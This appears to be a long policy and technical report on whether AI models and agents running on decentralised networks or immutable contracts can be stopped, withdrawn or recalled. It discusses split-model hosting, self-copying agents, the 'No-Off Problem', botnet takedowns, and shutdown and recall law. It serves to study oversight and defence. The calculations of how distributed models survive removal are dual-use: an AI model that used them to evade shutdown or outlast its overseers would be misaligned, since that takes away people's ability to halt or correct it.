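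A downloader first has to find members who have the file. Some BitTorrent users rely on a tracker, a server that keeps a list of them, and whoever runs the tracker can switch it off. Others use a distributed hash table, which spreads the list across the members, so seizing one machine removes very little of it. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020) explains that each entry is stored on a few computers whose ID numbers are close to the hash of the entry's key. A member looking for an entry asks its neighbours for computers with numbers closer to that hash, then asks those computers, and so on. In Kademlia, a common version, searching a network a thousand times larger takes only about ten more requests.

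New members still need the address of at least one existing member. They usually get it from a bootstrap node, a machine whose address comes with the software. Blocking the bootstrap nodes makes joining harder but doesn't disconnect existing members.

These measures can only withdraw a model. Neither network keeps a central count of downloads to show how many copies have spread. A file can also disappear from BitTorrent without anyone's intervention. If the last member with a complete copy goes offline and the others don't have all the pieces between them, nobody can finish the download.

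### Running one model on many machines

When BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, came out in 2022, anyone could download it but few people had the hardware to run it. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) described a way to split the work among volunteers, whose graphics cards each hold some of the model's layers. A user's request goes through the first layels on one machine, the next layers on another, and so on until the model produces a piece of text. BLOOM ran at about one step per second this way on consumer graphics cards. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) reports that Petals has also reached six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

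Several later systems also divide the work of running a model. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) lists exo, which connects different kinds of consumer devices, and EdgeShard, which splits a model between local devices and the cloud. *Parallax* (2025) proposes another decentralised service. Few people outside the field seem to depend on such systems yet. Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that decentralised infrastructure had yet to gain real adoption in mainstream AI. They added that its developers had mostly shown that it works, without comparing its cost with that of ordinary data centres.

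If the trading firm's agent used a network like Petals, no single company could close its account. The agent would still depend on the hosts, on the registry that records which host has which layers, and on the client software that connects them. The agent would stop if the network did, but volunteers could download BLOOM again and start a new network because BLOOM's weights are public.

### Training a model together

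Companies already train models across several data centres, but that doesn't make the training hard to stop, because one organisation still coordinates it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this "distributed" training and uses "decentralised" only for training on computers that a community provides, without a central coordinator. No project had become fully decentralised in that sense when the paper was written in July 2025, though several were trying.

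The main technical obstacle to decentralized training is communication between participants. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters with the simplest method over home connections would take about 5,000 years. Some newer methods let participants train separately for a while and then exchange compressed changes to the model. Others give each participant only part of the model and compress the data sent between parts.

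| Model | Project | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants, with up to 112 H100 chips in total |
| Consilience | Psyche, a network by Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, on the Bittensor blockchain | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with suitable hardware, normally at least eight B200 chips |
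| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Anyone whose computer passed the entry checks |

In its INTELLECT-2 project, Prime Intellect also used more than 800 machines to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. This kind of training is easier to spread across many machines because most of them only have to generate practice answers.

Models trained over peer-to-peer networks are well behind the frontier. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that their model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. This is a good result for a network open to strangers, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised projects had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier models. The amount they used had been growing about 20-fold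 a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, the decentralised projects would catch up in five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the networks would need to attract far more hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had the largest pool of donated computing power. At its peak, it could in theory have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. The organizers of a joint training network would have to persuade people to contribute that much again, and many of their computers would be poorly suited to the work.

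### Who can stop a training run

Covenant-72B shows how much an open network can depend on a few services. Each round of training went like this:

1. Every participant trained its own full copy of the model for 30 steps.
2. It compressed the resulting changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them to storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company.
3. A program called a validator tested whether changes improved the model, and chose which to use.
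4. All participants downloaded the chosen changes and applied them, so their copies matched again.

Cloudflare could have interrupted this by closing the storage accounts, and the validator's operator could have stopped choosing changes. The participants would still have had their copies, and might have moved to another storage company or agreed on another validator. Covenant AI has also published the finished model and versions from earlier in training.

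Participants also wanted to be paid. Bittensor issues tokens to groups called subnets that do AI-related work, and Covenant-72B ran on one of them. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets and controlling the three-person multisig used to upgrade the network. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied having any power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his holdings in the subnets because they weren't running, and that this affected payments just as anyone else's sales would. He didn't answer the claim about the multisig.

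Even if Steeves is right, a large holder can reduce a subnet's income by selling its tokens. The lower income takes away a reason to contribute computers but doesn't switch them off. Dare said his team would continue decentralised training elsewhere, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*.

Pluralis had more direct control over its run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped train Pluralis-8B over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The model was split into seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers. Each contributed machine held only one of the five middle stages, and Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, so it could have halted training by turning off either one.

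The company also ran the Authorizer, a service that checked each new machine and gave it a short-lived credential. Machines worked only with others that had a valid one. If Pluralis had stopped renewing credentials, each machine would have lost access to the network when its credential expired, much as the trading agent loses its permission when the firm doesn't renew its key. Contributors could have changed the published software to ignore the expiry, but they would still have needed the first and last stages.

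Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that this run was not decentralised. They also write that no single party ever has the full weights, but this seems true only of the contributors. Pluralis operated both end stages and saved copies of the middle stages in cloud storage, so it had everything needed to assemble the model.

### Forty hosts, with and without full copies

Suppose defenders try to remove 40 hosts, and each removal succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If every host has a full copy of the model, the chance that at least one copy survives is:

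1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5%

Now suppose the model is split into eight stages, with five hosts for each. It keeps running only if at least one host survives in every stage:

(1 − 0.9⁵)⁸ ≈ 0.08%

On average, four hosts survive in both cases. Any one of them is enough if it has a full copy, but four hosts with one stage each can't cover eight stages.

| Chance of removing each host | At least one full copy survives | The split model keeps running |
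|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 99.9% | 77.6% |
| 70% | more than 99.9% | 22.9% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 0.08% |
| 99% | 33.1% | almost 0% |

A split model can therefore cope with many members leaving at random, as Pluralis-8B did, and still be easy to halt through coordinated action. Defenders who know which five of the 40 hosts hold the same stage have a 59% chance of halting the model by trying to remove only those five. Its operators would need about 24 hosts per stage, or 192 in total, to give the model an even chance of surviving a 90% removal rate across the whole network.

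Removals are rarely independent. Hosts may rent machines from the same cloud company, live under the same government or run the same client software. If all 40 hosts depended on one service that defenders could shut down with probability 0.9, both kinds of network would have a 10% chance of surviving. The chance would fall from 98.5% for the full copies but rise from 0.08% for the split model, because its hosts would all survive or fail together. But if the shared service only connected the hosts, the full copies would remain on their disks and could be used again.

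The calculation also leaves out new hosts, which might join faster than defenders remove old ones. Qu and colleagues describe the same race for agents that rent computers and copy themselves. But a new host can take over a lost stage only if somebody still has its weights, as is the case with BLOOM, whose weights can be downloaded. If a model exists only in pieces, losing all five hosts of a stage destroys that stage's weights, and the other seven stages are useless unless someone trains a replacement.

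This fragility ends once anyone assembles a full copy of the model. Eight hosts, one from each stage, could assemble one by saving their parts at the same moment and combining them. After that, removing all 40 hosts would halt the network but not recall the model.

### Pieces that don't fit together later

Pluralis has a commercial reason to prevent anyone from getting a full copy of the model. It wants contributors to earn money when people use the model, and customers would have little reason to pay the network if they had their own copy. The obvious way to steal one is to join the network, save one stage of the model, leave, and rejoin under another name, repeating this until every stage has been saved.

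Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose changing the pieces regularly so that old and new ones don't match. At the boundary between two stages, the first host picks a random matrix T that has an inverse. It multiplies its output weights by T, and the next host multiplies its input weights by T⁻¹. The two changes cancel out:

T × T⁻¹ = I

I is the identity matrix, which leaves numbers unchanged, so the whole model gives the same answers as before. But a first stage saved on Monday does not work with a second stage saved on Tuesday, because the hosts have changed the boundary many times in between and thrown away the matrices.

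Suppose a thief has one machine in a pool of 1,000 that serves an eight-stage model with five replicas of each stage. Without the changes, a thief who kept rejoining would have a good chance of collecting every stage after about 200 rounds. With the changes, the chance after a million rounds is about three in a billion, by the paper's approximation. Long and colleagues tested the method on models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Making 10,000 changes barely affected the quality of the answers. Training mismatched pieces to work together took at least 60% as much text as training a model from scratch.

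The method doesn't protect against a group that holds every stage at the same moment, because those pieces still match. It assumes no attacker controls that much of the network. Backups like the ones Pluralis kept would be another way around it.

Such a model would be unusually easy to recall in one respect, because if nobody outside the network had a copy, stopping the network and deleting the pieces would leave nothing to run. Long's earlier paper nonetheless calls the "No-Off Problem" the main risk of this approach, because no single party can halt the model. He writes that all participants would have to withdraw their computers within a short time. This is too strong, since the model would also stop if every host of one stage left. His argument that departures raise the pay of the remaining hosts is more persuasive. If a network splits $1,000 a day equally among 40 hosts, each gets $25.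 If half leave out of concern about the model and the total stays the same, the rest get $50 each, and newcomers have more reason to join.

Long suggests that in an emergency outsiders could join a training run and spoil it with bad updates. This could work if the network checks only some contributions, but a validator like Covenant's is meant to reject such updates. The tactic becomes less useful to defenders as the network gets better at catching saboteurs. It also doesn't affect a finished model that the network is already serving.

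Long argues that joint ownership would reduce other risks, partly because no one could take the weights and strip out the safeguards. He works at Pluralis and is an author of all three of its papers discussed here, so independent tests of these claims would be valuable.

### What takedowns of botnets achieved

Police and companies have long shut down networks spread over many machines, including botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. In 2014, investigators from several countries broke up GameOver Zeus, a botnet whose computers passed commands to one another. They redirected the infected computers to servers under their own control. Within weeks, criminals were spreading a new version.

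Glupteba, a botnet of infected Windows computers around the world, received commands from ordinary control servers, so it wasn't truly peer-to-peer. But if those servers stopped responding, the infected computers looked up certain Bitcoin addresses and read the name of a new server from the latest transaction, which nobody could delete.

In December 2021 Google and several internet companies took down the control servers. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* says that over the previous year the company had also removed about 63 million Google Docs that spread the malware, along with 1,183 Google accounts and 908 cloud projects. Google also sued two suspected operators in Russia and predicted that they would try to use the Bitcoin fallback. The malware contained the wallet addresses and decryption keys because infected computers needed them to read the messages. Google found and published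 both, which let other defenders read the messages too.

A year later, the number of infected computers had fallen by 78%, according to Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*. A US court had also ruled against the defendants. But Google acknowledged that the operators were active again on other companies' platforms and on internet-connected devices.

The security company Nozomi Networks traced the botnet's return using public records on the Bitcoin blockchain. SecurityWeek reports that the campaign under way during Google's action stopped after about two months, and that the criminals needed six months to build the next one. The new campaign began in June 2022 and used more than a dozen Bitcoin addresses, compared with one in the first campaign. The Hacker News' *Glupteba Botnet* (2022) reports that the number of control servers hidden behind Tor, a network that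 conceals a server's location, had risen tenfold since the 2021 campaign.

Nozomi considered the new campaign much larger, which is compatible with Google's 78% because Nozomi's figures describe the criminals' infrastructure and Google counted victims. The operators may have needed more servers and addresses because defenders kept finding the old ones. Emotet, another botnet, also recovered after police disrupted it in 2021. Recorded Future (2022) judged from the number of servers it detected that Emotet was "back in full operation".

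Coordinated action against the Glupteba botnet gave defenders several months and greatly reduced the harm, but didn't eliminate the botnet. A similar result against a network running a dangerous model could give software companies time to fix the flaws it was exploiting. Defenders would need to keep watching for a replacement, especially if the weights were public.

### Large models need hardware that defenders can find

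Botnet malware is small enough to run unnoticed on an office computer or a home router, but a large model needs expensive specialised hardware. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments can intervene through this hardware even after a developer publishes the weights.

The hosts also have to stay in contact. After tests, Pluralis set a requirement that contributors to its training run have a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The machines in the run announced themselves in a distributed hash table so that others could send them work. Pluralis's monitoring program joined the network and read these announcements to list the machines present. A defender who gained entry to a similar network could make the same list, then look for the five hosts that share a stage.

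This works less well against small models, which people can run at home without joining a network, or against people who only share weight files.

Owners of infected computers usually want the malware gone, and security software can remove it. People who host a model have chosen to do so and may earn money from it. Defenders can find these hosts more easily than a botnet's victims, but can't expect them to cooperate.

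## Legal duties to stop, withdraw or recall

Hosts who won't cooperate voluntarily may still obey a court, but an order is useful only if its recipient can carry it out. A judge could order a cloud company to turn off the trading agent's server, or a stablecoin's issuer to freeze the agent's tokens, and either could comply within minutes. If the judge ordered the trading firm to change an immutable wallet contract, the firm could not comply, even if daily fines were bankrupting it.

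Lawmakers can try to prevent this by requiring developers to add a stop mechanism before releasing a system. The EU already has such a rule for some smart contracts but may soon repeal it.

### The EU's off switch for smart contracts

Article 36 of the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) covers smart contracts that carry out an agreement to make data available. According to the text reproduced in *Chapter VIII* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, such a contract must have a mechanism to end its transactions, and it must also have internal functions that can reset or stop it. The vendor must also control access to the contract, make it possible to archive its code and records, and sign a declaration that it meets the requirements. If there is no vendor, these duties fall on anyone who deploys such contracts for others as a business.

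This rule wouldn't cover the trading agent's wallet, because the wallet trades tokens and doesn't execute a data-sharing agreement. But if the firm bought market data through a contract that releases each day's prices on payment, the vendor of that contract would have to make it stoppable. A company that writes a contract only for internal use is exempt.

Blockchain developers object that a public blockchain can't accommodate a compulsory off switch. A European Commission staff paper, written to support a 2025 proposal to delete Article 36, largely accepts this. It argues that people trust these systems because nobody has special control over them, and that built-in stops or privileged access would weaken that trust. It also reports complaints that the article's scope is unclear and might cover ordinary software that merely automates access to data.

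The objection is right about a contract that is already running without a stop function, since nobody can add one, but it is less convincing for new contracts. According to a recital in the Data Act, the duty to allow termination implies the mutual consent of the parties. A developer could therefore write a contract that ends when both the buyer and the seller sign, with no administrator and no way to replace the code. This would be much harder for a contract that thousands of strangers share, because they would all have to agree or let somebody decide for them.

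Seneviratne's *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract “Kill Switch”* compares ways of stopping contracts on nine blockchain platforms. Ethereum, Cardano and Solana have no outside mechanism for stopping a contract, so the developer has to write one into the contract itself. Hyperledger Fabric and Corda, which companies use for private networks, give administrators more control. The comparison suggests that developers could comply with Article 36 on all nine platforms, but one of the methods it lists for Ethereum is self-destruct, which the network mostly disabled in March 2024.

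Article 36 was still law in early December 2026. A June draft of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept the plan to delete it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the two sides then have to agree on a text.

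Some members of Parliament want to keep the article. Benifei (2026) argues in *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* that deleting it would remove minimum safeguards that keep automated data sharing secure and controllable. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026) supports deletion and calls the provision impracticable. Neither side has much practical experience to cite. The Commission's staff found no reliable estimate of compliance costs and few organisations that had used smart contracts to share data.

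### Recalling a model that anyone can download

After a general-purpose AI model is released, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that its provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

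A developer can't avoid these powers by giving its model away. *Article 93 Power to request measures*, on Springlex, an unofficial online edition of EU law, defines providers to include those that supply a model free of charge. But the request goes to the provider, and after publication most copies belong to other people.

| Who has the model | Does an Article 93 request reach them? | What they could do |
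|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Yes | Delete its page, stop hosting the model, publish a warning, write to known customers |
| Someone who has retrained it heavily | Yes, if they count as the provider of a new model | The same for their own version |
| A site that stores other people's uploads | Not for storing them | Delete the copies it can identify |
| The trading firm, with a saved copy | No | Delete the copy or ignore the warning |

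The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Almost no hobbyist fine-tunes come near that threshold, and neither does compressing a model. Most derivatives therefore have no provider of their own for the Commission to contact.

The Act also defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but Article 93 applies the terms to models. If the Commission applies the same definitions to models, only the aim of a recall counts, so a developer that deleted its page and wrote to every customer it knew of could have complied in full, and fining it for the surviving copies would achieve nothing.

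The procedure is also slow. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. A recital reproduced in Springlex (2024) also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's rules on product checks. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before a decision, with an exception for urgent cases. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within hours, and even that was too late. The power is much more useful against a hosted model, or a developer that has announced a release but not yet published the weights.

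For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 14 requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the person overseeing the system halt it. This works whether or not the model inside has open weights. The duty doesn't cover the trading agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

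### Shutdown bills in the United States

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown".

The meaning of "full shutdown" changed as the bill went through the legislature. The version introduced in February covered all copies and derivatives on computers in a person's custody, control or possession, without specifying that this person had to be the developer. Developers of open models feared that they would have to guarantee the shutdown of copies on strangers' machines, which would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. The final version narrowed the definition to stopping the training, and stopping the model and any derivatives that the developer itself controlled.

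Under the bill's final wording, a developer that had published its weights could have met the shutdown requirement by switching off its own servers in an emergency, even if everyone else's copies kept working. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused catastrophic harm, which would have put some pressure on it before release. The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. That duty could have applied to a downloaded copy running on one of those clusters.

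Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how people used them. California's next major AI safety law, SB 53 of 2025, has no shutdown requirement. The original bill for Montana's Right to Compute Act, also of 2025, required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disconnect the AI and return to human control. The final law instead requires them to have a risk management policy.

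### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

American courts have dealt with an order against software that nobody could stop, a set of Ethereum contracts called Tornado Cash. It mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, waits while others do the same, and withdraws it to a new address with a cryptographic proof that doesn't reveal which deposit was theirs. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts. Some users wanted privacy for lawful payments, but North Korean hackers also used the service to launder stolen money.

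In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with the listed contracts. The contracts kept running, but GitHub quickly removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts, Circle froze its stablecoins in the listed addresses, and companies that connect ordinary users to Ethereum blocked requests to the contracts. Use fell sharply but never stopped, because anyone with the right software could still call the contracts directly. Like the withdrawal of a popular model, the sanctions reduced use by making access inconvenient for most people.

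Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block foreign "property". The court reasoned in three steps:

1. Property is something that a person can own, and an owner can keep other people from using it.
2. Nobody can keep anyone from using the immutable contracts, including the people who wrote them.
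3. The contracts are therefore not property, and the Treasury has no power under that law to block them.

The Treasury had argued that the programs were at least contracts or services. The judges replied that a contract needs a second party, and that the programs were tools that worked without anyone performing a service. They acknowledged that criminals did harm with the software but left it to Congress to change the law.

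The ruling covers one statute and only those contracts that nobody can alter, so a contract with an upgrade key could still count as property. It also doesn't protect people, so a court can still order an exchange to refuse certain deposits or a cloud company to close an account. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and the next month a Texas court barred the department from enforcing the original designation.

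In May 2024, by contrast, a Dutch court convicted one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He argued that he couldn't control what users did with the contracts. The judges answered that he and his colleagues had designed the contracts that way and could have built in measures against abuse. He appealed, and left custody in February 2025 with an electronic tag.

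In New York, prosecutors charged Roman Storm with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They pointed to what the developers kept after giving up the contracts, including a website that most customers used and tokens whose value rose with the service's popularity. In August 2025 the jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison. It couldn't agree on the other two charges, so those could be retried. A third developer, Roman Semenov, also faces charges, but the authorities hadn't arrested him by the time of Storm's trial.

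The licensing verdict worried other developers because it seemed to conflict with earlier guidance. Allen and colleagues note that in 2013 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit counted only "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, not ordinary users. Storm's lawyers argued that someone who never holds customers' money can't transmit it, but the judge had ruled before the trial that the criminal law doesn't require control of the money. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software that leaves users in control of their own assets, though a later administration could reverse that policy.

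### Where export controls still work

Export controls are one of the few legal tools that governments have already used to cut off a frontier model. In June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to disable two hosted models. According to Lawfare, it was the first US export control on an AI model itself rather than on the chips used to train it. The Commerce Department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. The order took effect quickly because a single company ran the models and could switch them off.

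The next day Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. The same order would have been useless against that model, because Z.ai is outside American jurisdiction and the weights were already public.

American export controls have generally not covered published information, since a licence can't keep a foreigner from reading what anyone can download. Following this principle, a rule announced in January 2025 restricted the export of certain advanced closed models but exempted models with public weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The government abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

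Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For a large model, there are at least three places to look:

- Before publication, a government can require a licence to release the weights. This is the only one of the three that could prevent copies from spreading, and it works only on developers within the government's reach.
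- After publication, it can restrict the sale of the chips needed to run the model, or require cloud companies to refuse certain foreign customers.
- It can also forbid its own companies to host the model or help a foreign customer adapt it.

The second and third measures would slow down someone who wanted to run a model as large as Kimi K3 for thousands of users, but would hardly affect someone running a model that fits on a laptop.

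Just Security points out that requiring a licence to publish model weights would destroy open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy. The requirement would also do little about domestic misuse. Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks just as the developers of closed models would. That seems the better use of the law, because developers can test a model and filter its training data, provided the duty applies before release.

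### Who pays when nobody can stop it

If no order can stop a system, a court can still decide who is liable for the harm. It might hold the deployer responsible for giving up control, as the Dutch judges did with Pertsev. Or the law might hold liable only people who still run the system or profit from it.

The case for making the deployer pay is that nobody else could have prevented the problem. Suppose the trading firm could add a safeguard for $50,000, and without it there is a 1% chance that the agent loses all $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000, so a firm liable for that loss would buy the safeguard. If a firm could escape liability by destroying its pause key, it would have a reason to destroy the key and skip the safeguard, while a careful competitor that kept its key would face lawsuits for not using it fast enough.

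This incentive weakens if the deployer has little money. A firm worth $3 million can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $30,000 and the safeguard now costs more than it saves. If the law required the firm to post a $10 million bond before launch, the expected cost would rise to at least $100,000, and the firm would again have a reason to buy the safeguard. The bond would also remain available to clients if the firm closed.

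Deployer liability is harder to defend for general-purpose software. Someone who publishes a model or a privacy tool can't choose its users, and might face claims decades later over uses that nobody foresaw. The threat would discourage cautious people from publishing useful code but barely affect reckless ones. Limiting liability to those who run or profit from the system avoids this and puts the duty on people who can still intervene, such as a host or a company that sells access. But it leaves no one to sue if an agent has no owner and covers its own running costs.

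Qu and colleagues consider treating such an agent as a legal person for limited purposes, as the law already does with companies. People could then sue it, and it might have to carry insurance. They warn that full legal personhood would protect whoever launched the agent from liability. They prefer to let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping liable anyone who materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it, especially anyone who left out legally required safeguards. If the agent's key is sealed, however, a court could freeze only assets that somebody else controls, such as stablecoins or a balance at an exchange.

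Existing law offers some support for suing developers. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida case from 2025 in which a judge let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also makes manufacturers liable for later defects that result from missing updates, if updates were within their control. A manufacturer that had given up the power to update might escape that claim, but an injured person could still argue that selling the product without a way to stop it was a defect from the start. The trading firm's clients would have to rely on other law anyway, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data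 but not purely financial losses.

The case for holding the deployer responsible is therefore strongest for an agent like the trading firm's. The firm chose the task, took the clients' money and could easily have set a spending limit or an expiry date. A researcher who publishes a small model for free is in a very different position. Even a well-designed rule would miss some of the people who matter most, since Qu and colleagues expect experimenters, ideologues and criminals to launch such agents anonymously. A court can't collect money from a deployer it can't identify, but it can still send an order to the host.

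## Weighing a binding promise against the power to correct

A developer who gives up control of a system takes a legal risk, as Pertsev's conviction showed, but may also win customers who wouldn't otherwise have trusted it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much people value the promise and how likely someone is to need to break it.

### Why giving up a power can pay

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a legal example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Companies have the right to sue and also the "right" to be sued. The second is useful because it lets a company make promises that people believe. Lenders would avoid a company that nobody could take to court.

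In another of his examples, a kidnapper has second thoughts and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim sincerely promises not to, but once free he would have every reason to talk. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to something shameful. The kidnapper could then reveal it if the victim talked, so he can believe the promise and let the victim go.

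Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning government can be tempted to break its promises. Suppose it wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never build dams to protect them. If people build there anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy, even if the government meant what it said. People foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build. A blockchain community that promises never to rescue careless developers faces the same temptation after a large theft.

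The trading firm might sincerely promise its clients an annual fee of 1%, or $500,000 on $50 million. But once they have invested, the firm could earn another $1 million a year by raising the fee to 3% if leaving is slow or expensive. Clients who expect this will not invest. If immutable code fixes the fee at 1%, the firm gives up only the chance to raise it, and it could not have charged these cautious clients more anyway, because they would not have invested without the guarantee.

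Users of an AI system have more to worry about than fees. With an upgrade key, the firm could replace the trading model with one that buys tokens the firm's owners want to sell, and the trades might look like ordinary bad judgement. Clients may therefore fear the key more than a bug, because they can pay an auditor to look for bugs in fixed code, but nobody can audit code the firm hasn't written yet.

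Attacks on bridges between blockchains only partly support that fear. Ahmadvand and colleagues studied 72 attacks and attribute $1.93 billion of losses to bugs, which were behind 43 of the attacks, and $176 million to stolen or misused administrative keys. Since 2023, 88% of losses have come from the way people set up and ran the bridges. Over the whole period, however, most losses of this kind came from stolen signing keys, which a bridge with immutable code would also need. Removing upgrade keys would have prevented only a small part of the damage. But a list of thefts leaves out the broken promises that Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts, in which operators lawfully use their keys to raise a fee or change a model.

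### Why keeping a choice open can pay

The firm can keep its upgrade key now and destroy it next year, but it can't get the key back after destroying it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice about developing wild land. They showed that when people expect to learn more, the reversible choice has an extra value, called option value, which they will overlook if they compare only today's expected benefits.

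Suppose the firm would earn an extra $1 million in fees by giving up the key now instead of next year. There is also a 4% chance that a year of use would reveal a flaw in the contract in time to repair it, and that flaw would cost $50 million if nobody could repair it. Giving up the key now earns $1 million but adds an expected loss of $2 million, so the firm should wait. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be $500,000, and the firm should give up the key now.

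Waiting is valuable only if the firm would learn something and act on it. AI deployers usually have a lot to learn. Hu and Fangting draw on earlier work that compares an AI agent's objective to an incomplete contract. Nobody can write instructions for every situation, so the agent's owner has to notice when it drifts and correct it. An owner who gives up the power to correct an agent relies on the original instructions to cover whatever happens.

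The two arguments are hard to reconcile because the firm needs the key to repair a flaw but could use the same key to exploit the clients. A sensible choice therefore requires estimating how large each danger is.

### The cost of an override

Elem and Talmon offer a formula for comparing emergency arrangements:

expected cost = standing cost + Σ [probability of event × (containment time × damage rate + disruption)]

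The standing cost, which the paper calls the centralization cost, is what a project loses because somebody has the power to intervene, even if nobody ever uses it. For the trading firm, this would include lost fees from clients who stay away. The sum covers each type of harmful event that could occur. Containment time is how long the damage continues before somebody stops it, and disruption is the one-off harm the intervention does to everyone else.

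To apply the formula to the $50 million agent, suppose there is only one type of incident, in which the agent loses $20 million an hour until the money runs out after two and a half hours. This is much faster than in the earlier examples. Each intervention causes $1 million of disruption. The standing costs and probabilities are for one year, and all figures are illustrative.

| Who can intervene | Standing cost | Time to stop the agent | Cost if an incident happens | Expected cost at 5% probability | Expected cost at 1% probability |
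|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few keyholders | $1.0 million | 0.5 hours | $11 million | $1.55 million | $1.11 million |
| A council | $0.4 million | 1.25 hours | $26 million | $1.70 million | $0.66 million |
| A vote | $0.1 million | 72 hours | $51 million | $2.65 million | $0.61 million |
| Nobody | $0 | Never | $50 million | $2.50 million | $0.50 million |

With keyholders, for example, an incident causes $10 million of damage in half an hour, plus $1 million of disruption. At a 5% probability, that adds an expected $550,000 to the standing cost of $1 million.

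Having no override is cheapest below about 1.7%, the council is cheapest from there to 4%, and the keyholders are cheapest above that, although they are the most expensive arrangement at 1%. The vote is never the cheapest because the money is gone long before anyone counts the votes, and the intervention then adds disruption to a total loss.

The speed of the damage matters as much as its probability. If the agent lost $500,000 an hour, as in the earlier examples, the council would be the cheapest choice at both probabilities, at $480,000 and $416,000. The losses during the extra 45 minutes it needs would be smaller than the cost of the extra distrust that the keyholders attract.

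### Why a power to stop costs less than a power to change

The table leaves out the chance that someone steals the keys. Suppose the keyholders can replace the wallet's code, and there is a 2% chance each year that a thief gets enough keys to do so and takes the $50 million. That adds $1 million to the expected cost. At an incident probability of 5%, the keyholders' total rises to $2.55 million, slightly more than the cost of having no override.

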